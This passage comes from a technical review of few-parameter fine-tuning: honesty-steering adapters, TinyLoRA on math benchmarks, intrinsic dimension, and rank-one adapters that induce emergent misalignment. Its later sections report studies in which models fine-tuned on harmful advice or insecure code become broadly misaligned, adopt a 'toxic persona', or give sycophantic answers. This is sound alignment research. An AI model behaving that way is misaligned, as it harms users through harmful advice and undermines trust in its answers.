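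The score, Steering F1, rewards a method for flipping answers in the intended direction and penalizes other flips. Suppose that, on 100 honesty questions, steering flips 30 answers the right way and 5 the wrong way. The net number of correct flips is 25, so recall is 25%. If steering also flips 25 answers to control questions about arithmetic or favorite colors, precision is 25/(25 + 25), or 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, about 33 on a scale of 100. The score is zero if steering flips at least as many answers the wrong way as the right way. The full metric also weights flips by the model's initial confidence and penalizes weak shifts.

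*AntiPaSTO* reports a score of 31.2 for its adapter on Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google. Telling the model to be honest or dishonest scored 4.5, more elaborate prompts written by another language model scored 13.0, and adding a steering vector scored zero. The adapter also beat the elaborate prompts on four of five other values, including friendliness and responsibility, though the results varied widely between runs.

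The steering was not very specific to honesty. On Gemma-3-1B, the adapter flipped 47% of answers to the control questions, compared with 13% for simple prompting. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, moving the steering setting from one end of its range to the other shifted the log-odds by 0.8 on honesty questions, 1.0 on math questions and 1.6 on arbitrary preferences. Prompting did worse on this model in a different way, because the honest and dishonest prompts moved its answers to the honesty questions in the same direction.

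### Why scaling alone failed

Clark removed or replaced one part of the method at a time on Gemma-3-1B. Each score below is an average over three runs, except for scaling without rotation, which had two.

| Version | Steering F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.4 | 5.5 |
| Rotation without scaling | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Scaling without rotation | 0.2 | not given |
| LoRA instead of the SVD adapter | 1.0 | 0.5 |
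| Randomly selected singular directions | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| No limit on probability shifts | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| No requirement of opposite movement | 17.5 | 4.5 |

The simplest explanation is that honesty steering needs new links between directions, which rotation can provide but scaling can't. This fits the evidence that ordinary fine-tuning mostly rotates singular vectors. If so, SVF would probably fail on honesty too.

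The LoRA result makes that reading less certain. LoRA can create new links and is not confined to the model's singular directions, yet it scored only 1.0. A lack of expressive power probably doesn't explain the low score. At any setting of the dial, the full adapter's update has rank at most 128, so a rank-128 LoRA could reproduce it exactly. Clark tried ranks up to 96, enough to copy the update's 96 strongest directions, and also tried versions with two adapters. LoRA either failed to learn or satisfied the training objective without producing the intended behavior. Good LoRA weights probably existed, but training didn't find them.

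Clark suggests that the problem lies in training weights rather than activations, but this can't be the whole explanation because the SVD adapter also changes weights. The singular directions may make the search easier by confining it to changes that are less likely to break the model.

Scaling could have failed for the same kind of reason. Near-zero scores seem to be common in this setup whenever training goes slightly wrong. Clark applies the requirement of opposite movement only in the second half of training. Applying it from the start cut the score from about 15 to below 1, while dropping it entirely lowered the score by only 18%. A change in timing, with the same adapter and the same expressive power, therefore caused a failure almost as complete as that of scaling alone.

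The comparison between scaling and rotation is also uneven, because rotating 128 directions involves 128 × 127/2 = 8,128 free parameters, while scaling them involves 128. Scaling without rotation is much narrower than SVF, since it can adjust only about a ninth of the singular values in each matrix it changes, and it leaves many matrices unchanged. The choice of directions, which full SVF would not have to make, mattered a great deal even with rotation, since selecting them at random reduced the score to 1.8.

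To separate the two explanations, one could take a successful adapter's update, write it in the singular directions of the original weights, and delete every off-diagonal entry. This leaves the closest update that scaling the singular values alone could make. If this update still steers the model, the earlier singular-value training failed to find a solution that exists. If it doesn't, further training from that point would test whether other multipliers work better.

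The evidence that adding scaling to rotation helps is weaker than the table suggests. The score doubles from 10.7 to 21.4, but with three runs per method, the difference is only about twice its standard error. The full method's advantage over LoRA is more than six times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

*AntiPaSTO* is also inconsistent about its results. It calls each component "load-bearing" after the ablation, but its discussion of limitations suggests that the SVD adapter may not be, even though replacing it with LoRA removed 96% of the score. A list of failed ideas credits scaling alone with "some improvement", which is hard to reconcile with 0.2. On the same model, the full method averages 31.2 in the main results and 21.4 in the ablation. This 9.8-point gap is nearly as large as the 10.7 points that scaling appears to contribute.

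It is unclear how far these results extend to larger models. Clark developed the method mainly on Gemma-3-1B, in more than 2,400 runs, and this may have favored the full method over its reduced versions. With default settings, the other models of up to 4 billion parameters scored between 5.5 and 38.7. Most starting points failed on the 12- and 14-billion-parameter models, though the best runs reached 43.9 and 25.7, respectively. The best run on Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.4, less than half the score of simple prompting.

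### Rescaling components from other decompositions

SVD is only one way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. It chooses orthogonal directions by how strongly the matrix acts on them, which doesn't guarantee that a piece corresponds to anything meaningful in the model's behavior. The interpretability company Goodfire developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to find more meaningful pieces. VPD splits the weights into simple components so that only a small fraction of them is needed to account for the model's behavior on any one input.

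Fine-tuning can then train a multiplier for each of a few chosen components. The update has the same form as in SVF, except that the components need not be orthogonal and their number can exceed the rank of the matrix. The hope is that someone who knows what each component does can predict the side effects of changing it.

The goal of an early test was to destroy a 67-million-parameter language model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Training a single multiplier on about four tokens of German text raised the model's error on German to the level of random guessing, with little damage to English. Rank-one LoRAs on all the model's matrices needed 32 tokens. In the better of two solutions, the multiplier became negative, which reversed the effect of the component it scaled.

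A first attempt used 16 components and also damaged French, Spanish and Italian. According to automatically generated descriptions, most of the 16 responded to foreign languages in general. Keeping only the one described as specific to German spared French and Spanish but not Italian, and closer inspection showed that this component also responded to Italian. A rank-one LoRA confined to the same matrix still damaged all three languages, so the benefit came from the choice of component and not just from editing a single matrix.

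The comparison on training text makes the multiplier look better than it should, because the decomposition and the descriptions had already used a large amount of text, including German. The test also removed an ability from a very small model. Adding a behavior could be much harder, since rescaling existing components cannot create new ones.

### Untested behaviors

Refusal and sycophancy would be the easiest alignment behaviors to test with SVF and reinforcement learning. Rewards can only strengthen answers that the model already gives at least occasionally. Sun and colleagues warn that a weak starting model may earn too few rewards for SVF to work. A chat model already refuses some requests and accepts others, and it agrees with users some of the time, so a grader would have examples of both kinds to reward or punish. Testing reward hacking would also require tasks with loopholes that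 the model sometimes finds by itself.

Emergent misalignment would be harder to produce this way. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions before fine-tuning, so there would have been almost no such answers to reward. A researcher could instead use SVF for supervised training on insecure code, but the results for singular values conflict most in supervised training. If the model stayed well behaved, the researcher would first have to check that it had learned to write insecure code.

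## Training with tens of parameters: mathematical reasoning

Researchers have taken parameter restriction furthest in mathematical reasoning, where Morris and colleagues trained as few as one parameter. Solving math problems is a capability, not an alignment behavior. A model may get a math problem wrong because it can't solve it, whereas it can often answer a request it refuses. We therefore can't infer from the math results how many parameters it takes to change refusal or sycophancy, but those results are the best measurements of how much a tiny update can change a model.

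Morris and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold outside math. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies their method to a robot's style of movement, training between a handful and a few hundred parameters to change how high the robot holds an object while carrying it.

### How TinyLoRA works

LoRA-XS trains a small matrix R for each weight matrix, so it needs at least one trainable parameter per weight matrix, and a large model has hundreds of these matrices. TinyLoRA, by Morris and colleagues, gets below this limit in two steps.

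It first replaces R with a weighted sum of random matrices:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V hold only the top r singular directions and values of W. Each Pᵢ is a fixed random r-by-r matrix, and training adjusts only the coefficients vᵢ. The second step is to share these coefficients across many weight matrices.

For example, if the matrix W has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and there is one coefficient v and one random matrix P with rows (0.5, −1) and (2, 0.3), the update is v times the matrix with rows (1.5, −3) and (2, 0.3). Training can scale this update or reverse its sign, but it can't change the proportions between the four entries. Unlike SVF, the update can create new links between singular directions, but the random choice of P determines which ones before training starts.

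The main experiments use r = 2, so the update to each weight matrix has rank at most two. Larger values of r made the results worse, perhaps because they made training harder. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 weight matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers, so each of 13 coefficients can serve about 15 matrices. Every matrix has its own random P, so the same coefficient changes each of them differently.

### How large the gains are

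Morris and colleagues train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several answers to each problem, four in the GSM8K runs, and an exact-match check gives each answer a reward R of 1 or 0. The weight of an answer in the update is

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

so training favors answers that did better than the others to the same problem. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the problem contributes nothing.

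Training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

The starting score of 76% is probably too low. Another table in the same paper gives 88.2% for the untrained model and 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version. If the model starts at 88.2%, training 13 parameters adds only about three points, and supervised training lowers the score.

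An independent rerun found an even smaller gain. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, measured Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K accuracy before training at 90.9% with sampling (picking each token at random according to its probability) and 91.7% with greedy decoding (always picking the most probable token). Training up to 16 TinyLoRA coefficients with GRPO on competition problems raised the sampled score by at most 0.4 points.

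Morris and colleagues also report large gains on harder benchmarks after training on competition problems. The table compares their scores with the greedy-decoding scores that Kulkarni and colleagues measured, without further training, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model.

| Benchmark | "Untrained" (Morris) | 13 numbers (Morris) | Untrained base (Kulkarni) | Untrained Instruct (Kulkarni) |
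|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 91.8 | 88.0 | 91.7 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 75.4 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 27.1 | 32.7 | 41.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 36.3 | 28.6 | 36.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Average | 40.3 | 50.1 | 40.6 | 51.4 |

The "untrained" scores look like those of the base model, and the scores after training look like those of an Instruct model with no further training. Morris and colleagues took the untrained scores from an earlier paper, SimpleRL-Zoo, which applied reinforcement learning to base models. Most of the ten-point average gain may therefore be the difference between the base and Instruct models. The two groups used different evaluation setups, so the comparison is not exact, but it is hard to rely much on the reported gains for this model.

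The evidence that tiny updates work is better for the base model. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 16 coefficients on the MATH training set, with the following results.

| Base Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled, untrained | 64.9 | 43.5 |
| Sampled, 16 numbers | 79.7 | 58.3 |
| Greedy, untrained | 88.0 | 64.0 |
| Greedy, 16 numbers | 88.7 | 68.6 |

Training raises the sampled scores by almost 15 points. But on GSM8K, switching from sampling to greedy decoding raises the untrained model's score by 23 points, and training the 16 parameters then adds less than one point. Most of the benefit of training on GSM8K may therefore come from making the model's output less random, so that it more often gives the answers that were already most likely. Reduced randomness cannot explain the 4.6-point gain on MATH-500, which was measured with greedy decoding.

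Other model families improved much less. With up to four coefficients, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B gained at most 1.9 points. These models solved only 1% to 3% of the training problems at the start, and in 90% or more of the groups all four answers received the same reward, so GRPO had little training signal. But a search method that doesn't depend on such groups did no better.

Morris and colleagues also found that Llama models need about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. They suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, some of the apparent gain in reasoning from training a few parameters could be better recall of familiar material.

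### Why reinforcement learning might need fewer parameters

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training to how much information the model must absorb in each. A worked solution contains many details that don't affect whether it is correct, such as its wording and layout. Supervised training rewards the model for predicting these details too, because the data doesn't distinguish them from the ones that matter.

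In reinforcement learning, the only new information is the reward. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, so sampling four answers to a problem provides at most four bits. Features that help the model succeed recur in rewarded answers, while irrelevant features vary from sample to sample and cancel out. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) similarly explains why LoRA with minimal rank can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

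The argument gives a reason to expect a difference, but it doesn't imply that 13 numbers are enough. Morris and colleagues made three passes over GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, with four answers per problem on each pass, so the rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits. That is more than 400 times the 208 bits that 13 numbers of 16 bits each can hold.

It also combines two differences between the methods: how much feedback the model gets, and whether it trains on its own text. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) separate these differences in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained an ordinary LoRA version of Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning to serve as the teacher. A TinyLoRA student then wrote its own answers, and the teacher gave feedback on every token, a technique called on-policy distillation.

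This feedback is far denser than one reward per answer, yet the student's rewards on math were about 10% higher than with direct reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. If the amount of feedback were the problem, the denser feedback should have exceeded the tiny adapter's capacity. Across math, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

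The argument may still hold in a narrower form, where the important factor is how much of the target the model can't already predict. The teacher and student started from the same model, so the student could probably match the teacher's preferences easily. Imitating the unfamiliar style of human-written solutions may use up the adapter's small capacity, which could also explain SVF's losses on worked solutions.

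Supervised training can also succeed with few parameters when the targets are short. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta trained RoBERTa-Large, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With about 200 trainable parameters, the model reached 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. Each label is a yes or a no, so there is no irrelevant wording to learn.

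The form of longer targets also matters. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) links more effective ways of writing out the reasoning to fewer required parameters in supervised training on GSM8K. Ordinary supervised training of the same 13 coefficients on the model's own correct solutions would directly test the remaining argument.

### Random subspaces and plentiful solutions

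*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) provides the standard explanation of how a few numbers multiplying random matrices can improve a model. It starts with a toy problem that has 1,000 adjustable numbers, where the first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. With only ten constraints, one can move from any solution in 990 independent directions and still have a solution. The solution set therefore has dimension 990, and its codimension, the total dimension minus the dimension of the set, is 10.

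Now choose d random directions and allow movement only along them:

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the starting point, the columns of P are the random directions, and z contains the d trained numbers. The ten constraints become ten linear equations in d unknowns. Random equations of this kind almost always have a solution if d is at least 10, and almost never if d is smaller. Nobody has to know in advance which directions are useful.

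Similarly, a random line in three-dimensional space will almost always hit a given plane (codimension 1) but almost always miss a given line (codimension 2). Li and colleagues define a problem's intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of random directions at which solutions appear.

Real solution sets are not flat or infinite, so the rule is only approximate. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) define intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the solution set with probability one. For flat sets, this equals the codimension. For any bounded set, it equals the full number of parameters, because a random plane of any lower dimension can miss the set. A ball in a room has codimension zero, but a random line may pass beside it. Araya and colleagues therefore suggest requiring only a high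 probability of meeting the set, or also counting near-solutions.

Li and colleagues use a tolerance of this kind, counting a network as a solution if it reaches 90% of the performance of normal training. By this standard, a network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 trained parameters to recognize handwritten digits. Across networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the required number varied by a factor of only 1.33, so almost every additional weight made the solution set larger.

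Success with few random directions thus measures how common solutions are near the starting point, not whether those directions are special. TinyLoRA uses random mixtures of the top two singular directions of each matrix. Training four coefficients raised base Qwen2.5-7B's sampled score on MATH-500 by an average of 6.9 points across eight sets of random matrices. Many different small sets of numbers may produce the same behavior, which matters for the localization claim discussed later.

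The measured dimension also depends on how well training searches the space. With only a few coefficients, Kulkarni and colleagues could replace GRPO with Bayesian optimization, which scores one setting at a time on 256 training problems and chooses the next using a statistical model of all the scores so far. On base Qwen2.5-7B with two coefficients and the same random matrices, GRPO gained 2.2 points on MATH-500 and Bayesian optimization gained 7.1, so GRPO had missed better settings. Bayesian optimization lost its advantage on this model at eight coefficients and did worse than GRPO at 64 and 256.

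Pretraining makes solutions more plentiful. As Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks kept falling, even though pretraining never used the tasks' labeled examples. Larger models also tended to need fewer trained parameters. On the sentence-comparison task, RoBERTa-Large needed 207, while the smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896.

Morris and colleagues found the same trend among Qwen2.5 models of different sizes when they measured the smallest update that reached 95% of a model's peak performance. This measure favors larger models. By the figures in their table, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model already has 96% of the fully fine-tuned score on GSM8K, compared with 87% for the 3-billion-parameter model, so it would need no update.

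The rerun by Kulkarni and colleagues gives some support that doesn't rely on this threshold. Training 16 coefficients on the same competition problems raised the sampled GSM8K score by 14.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter base model but by only 4.8 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, even though the smaller model had much more room to improve. Morris and colleagues go further, suggesting that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of trained values for many tasks, but they tested no models near that size.

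### Selecting a behavior and storing it

TinyLoRA's 13-number update takes up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is too small to hold a method for solving word problems, but the update doesn't need to contain one. The frozen weights, which occupy about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits each, already contain whatever the model knows about arithmetic, language and solving problems. Similarly, a 13-digit ISBN can identify a book without containing its text because libraries and booksellers already have the book and a catalog.

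The catalog consists of the singular directions, the random matrices and the rule for which weight matrices share a coefficient. Anyone with the original model, the code and the random seed can reconstruct the catalog. The 13 numbers specify a fine-tuned model only when combined with it, and the same numbers would produce a different model if the random matrices were different.

Twenty-six bytes can distinguish at most 2²⁰⁸ versions of the model, and training selects one of them. Choices made outside training also help, such as the learning rate, which Morris and colleagues picked from seven candidates for each update size. Aghajanyan and colleagues similarly interpret intrinsic dimension as the length of a task's description for someone who already has the pretrained model.

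A short description does limit one kind of storage, because an update of a few bytes can't memorize thousands of training answers. Zhu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about performance on new problems. If C is the compressed size of the update in bits and m is the number of training problems, the main term in the possible drop from training accuracy is about

√(C · ln 2 / 2m).

For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, this is about 10 percentage points. The calculation covers only the update, not what the frozen model may have memorized during pretraining.

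It is less clear what these few trained parameters change in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve the problems and only its style has to change, for example toward longer answers. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026), in *Tina*, similarly propose that reinforcement learning with ordinary LoRA quickly teaches the format of good reasoning and leaves the model's knowledge mostly intact. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at five LoRA ranks from 4 to 64, and the average scores stayed between 47% and 49%, with no steady improvement at higher ranks. This suggests that the adapter's size did not limit the model, though it doesn't show that format was what changed.

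Kulkarni and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often got stuck repeating itself under greedy decoding, which ruined a large share of its GSM8K answers. Tuning two coefficients with Bayesian optimization raised its score from 41.5% to about 69%, partly by stopping the repetition, since the model could already solve many of the problems it had failed to finish.

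## Rank-one adapters and broadly harmful personas

A single rank-one adapter on one weight matrix can make a 14-billion-parameter model broadly misaligned. The adapter has thousands of trainable parameters, but at every token it adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so researchers can directly examine the direction it learned. They can also find a direction for misalignment by comparing the model's activations during harmful and harmless answers. The two directions are almost perpendicular, yet each can make the model misbehave in the same broad way.

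### A steering vector whose strength varies

A rank-one adapter consists of two trained vectors, a and b. For an input x, the output of the adapted matrix is

W′x = Wx + s(a·x)b,

where s is a constant fixed before training. The product a·x is a single number that measures how strongly x points along a. The adapter therefore adds the same vector b every time, and only the amount varies. Suppose a is (4, 5, 6), b is (1, 2, 3) and s is 1. The input (1, 0, 0) gives a·x = 4, so the adapter adds (4, 8, 12). The input (1, −1, 0) gives −1, so it subtracts (1, 2, 3).

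If the adapter sits on an MLP's down-projection, its last matrix, b is added directly to the residual stream and acts as a steering vector. An ordinary steering vector has the same strength at every token, and in *AntiPaSTO* a person sets that strength. The adapter's strength depends on the input, so it could in principle act only on medical questions, for example. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) similarly describes each part of a related adapter as a condition direction paired with a steering direction.

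Because a rank-one adapter computes one number per token, researchers can look for the text that makes this number large. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, put an adapter on each of the seven matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained them on 1,000 solutions written by a reasoning model. The adapters recovered 73% to 90% of the benchmark gains of full fine-tuning. In an automated check, 22% of the 448 numbers were rated as responding to one clear kind of text. But steering with the adapters' directions had little effect until the added vectors were more than 50 times the normal size of the activations. With this many adapters, their varying strengths and how they combine may matter more than any one direction.

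A higher-rank adapter can also act like a single steering vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B to pick the risky option in invented scenarios, using a rank-64 LoRA on one MLP matrix. They then compared the vectors the adapter added at 40 tokens, half of them from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pointed along the same line, although the adapter could have used 64 directions.

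### Removing a misalignment direction

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied emergent misalignment by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on health questions with harmful answers. They used nine rank-one adapters, each on the down-projection of a different layer. On general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, the resulting model gave coherent but misaligned answers 11.25% of the time.

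They then computed a direction for misalignment at each layer:

r = (mean activation over misaligned answers) − (mean activation over aligned answers).

They removed it by subtracting each activation's component along r. Removing each layer's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 11.25% to 0%, and using just one layer's direction reduced them to 1%.

Removing the medical model's misalignment direction also reduced misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5% in a different fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B, which was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports and had 336 adapters instead of nine. Adding a misalignment direction from a larger medical fine-tune made the original chat model give misaligned answers up to 50% of the time.

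The nine adapters differed in function. Soligo and colleagues used a simple classifier to distinguish misaligned medical answers from aligned ones using only the nine values of a·x. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two adapters seemed to be specific to medical misalignment and six to misalignment in general, and steering with the two groups separately supported this division.

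### Two nearly perpendicular directions

Soligo and colleagues also trained a model with only one rank-one adapter. The cosine similarity between the adapter's b and the misalignment direction at the same layer was only 0.04, so the misalignment direction accounts for 0.16% of b's squared length (the square of 0.04). If misalignment had a single direction, b should have pointed along it.

Two such vectors can still have the same effect, because later layers may respond to only part of each. If those layers respond only to the first number in a vector, then (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have identical effects, although their cosine similarity is 1/26, or about 0.04. Even perpendicular vectors can have the same effect. If the next step adds a vector's two numbers, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both produce 1.

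Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state this in general form. For a small steering strength α, the model's output scores change by approximately αJv, where v is the steering vector and J is a matrix describing how the outputs respond to small changes in the activations. If Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, however different they look. The argument requires J to ignore some directions, ideally the same ones for every prompt.

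Their experiments are weaker evidence than the algebra. In two models, adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector changed the scores for traits such as politeness by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors from two extraction methods produced similar sentiment scores despite a cosine similarity of −0.54. But two vectors will also give similar scores if neither has much effect.

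In a more practical test, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in *Playing Devil's Advocate*. They compared three of Lu and colleagues' role vectors (skeptic, judge and devil's advocate) with a vector built specifically from sycophantic and honest answers. On questions where the user states a philosophical opinion, the role vectors reduced sycophancy on average 68% as much as the targeted vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Every role vector's cosine similarity with the targeted vector was below 0.17 in absolute value. The Qwen result is less impressive than it looks, because random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy, and the three roles beat the random average by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma.

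For the single-adapter model, Soligo and colleagues tested two explanations. One is that b and the misalignment direction share a small relevant part and differ in a large irrelevant part. Removing the misalignment direction from b reduced misalignment by 30%, a large drop for a direction that accounts for only 0.16% of b's squared length. But if the shared part fully explained the effect, misalignment should have disappeared. In the example with (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5), removing the first vector's direction from the second lowers the second's effect by only 4%. The observed 30% drop falls between these two outcomes.

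Removing the misalignment direction from the entire residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%. This also removed a component along the direction that the adapter did not add, so the larger drop doesn't show that most of the adapter's effect passes through the direction.

The other explanation is that the two vectors start out different and converge in later layers. Soligo and colleagues tested this by steering the original model with each vector separately and comparing the resulting changes in later activations. The cosine similarity between the changes reached 0.42, much higher than with random vectors. They describe this partial convergence as initial evidence.

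### Different training data, different directions

The medical and sports datasets both consist of advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) tested whether the misalignment direction carries over to data in another format. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the average cosine similarity between directions was 0.77 for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Even rewriting the medical advice as code with the same content reduced the similarity to 0.46 in a Qwen model.

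The removal test is more informative than the cosine, because the single adapter shows that two directions with a low cosine can still work the same way. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. It is unclear why removing a nearly perpendicular direction would more than triple the rate, and removing a random direction would be a useful control.

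*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) included that control in a similar test on Qwen2.5-32B. The paper's medical model gave misaligned answers 21% of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced this to 10%, while removing a random one left it at about 22%. Removing the direction derived from insecure code did not eliminate the behavior either.

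High cosine similarities can also mislead, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, which makes unrelated vectors look alike. The directions from financial and sports advice had a cosine similarity of 0.57, but it fell to 0.04 when Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this uneven variation. Across four datasets, the corrected similarities ranged from 0.03 to 0.27. They conclude that the datasets share part of a misalignment subspace, but no single axis is common to all four.

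Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found a similar result with a different method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, each with its own direction, only a few of which are active at once. From the 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, and different training datasets activated different mixtures of the ten.

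### Why training finds the general solution

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) studied why a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice becomes broadly misaligned instead of learning only to give bad medical advice. A panel of experts had failed to predict this broader effect in a preregistered survey. Ordinary fine-tuning produced general misalignment, so the researchers added a KL divergence loss to produce the narrow kind. They could then compare a direction for general misalignment with one for narrow misalignment.

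The general direction achieved a lower loss than the narrow one and was more robust to perturbation. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for text like that used in pretraining. These properties would make it easier to find during training, because a small change along an influential direction has a large effect. A narrow solution must make the model give bad medical advice without changing its other behavior. Training with the KL loss did produce a narrow solution, so the general one was not the only one available.

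Wang and colleagues at OpenAI give a compatible explanation based on personas. The model learns to imitate the many characters in its pretraining text, some of them malicious. Amplifying a malicious character lowers the training loss by making bad advice more probable, but the character also behaves badly in other ways. Their reinforcement learning results support this account, since rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned too. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, so the general behavior seems to need little specification.

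To measure the advantage directly, Drake and Eberstadt pushed the model's activations slightly toward their misalignment direction before any fine-tuning and recorded how quickly its loss on the training data changed. The slope was −0.52 for insecure code and close to zero for a random direction. But the slope was −0.37 for secure code, so most of the benefit does not depend on the code being insecure.

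Li and colleagues doubt the persona explanation. They measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models simply told to act evil showed no consistent pattern. An evil persona that applied everywhere should not weaken with distance. But both accounts could be partly right for a rank-one adapter, because b could supply the persona while a·x shrinks as prompts become less like the training data.

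### The effect of rank

If general misalignment is a shortcut, a small adapter might rely on it more than a large one. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), the research organization FAR.AI proposed that a low-capacity adapter cannot build new features for writing insecure code, so training amplifies an existing persona that would write such code. FAR.AI predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks, because adapters of very low rank would learn too little to change the model and those of very high rank could learn the task without changing the model's character.

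FAR.AI fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds for each. Loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as rank increased. Average misalignment started low, peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell, as predicted.

The peak is weak evidence for several reasons that FAR.AI lists. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of these came from two questions, one about making a quick buck and one asking for the model's wish. Other questions showed different patterns. Significant misalignment also remained at high ranks, where the hypothesis predicts almost none. Above rank 192, FAR.AI had to store the weights at lower precision to fit them in memory, so those runs differ from the others in precision as well as rank.

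Drake and Eberstadt found no intermediate peak. They trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same insecure code, with one run per rank.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of prose answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because models with higher-rank adapters more often answered ordinary questions in code, which cannot be scored as misaligned prose. Misalignment fell as rank increased on both measures. In four further runs of each method, an average of 3.4% of answers were misaligned with rank-32 LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning.

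The two sweeps may show different parts of the same curve. When Drake and Eberstadt used a lower learning rate, the rank-one adapter did not learn to write code, and the model was no more misaligned than one trained on secure code. This is the failure that FAR.AI expected at the lowest ranks. At every learning rate Drake and Eberstadt tried, the rank-64 adapters fitted the training data better than the rank-one adapters, so the table reflects differences in training progress as well as rank.

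Emergent misalignment can occur without tightly restricting fine-tuning, and a tight restriction does not always produce it. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave 22% misaligned answers in the same model, close to the 25% from LoRA. When fine-tuned on insecure code, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions gave at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank.

### Installing and suppressing traits with persona vectors

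A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. Researchers usually compute it from the difference in a model's activations under opposite instructions, such as "be evil" and "be kind", so they don't need a fine-tuned model.

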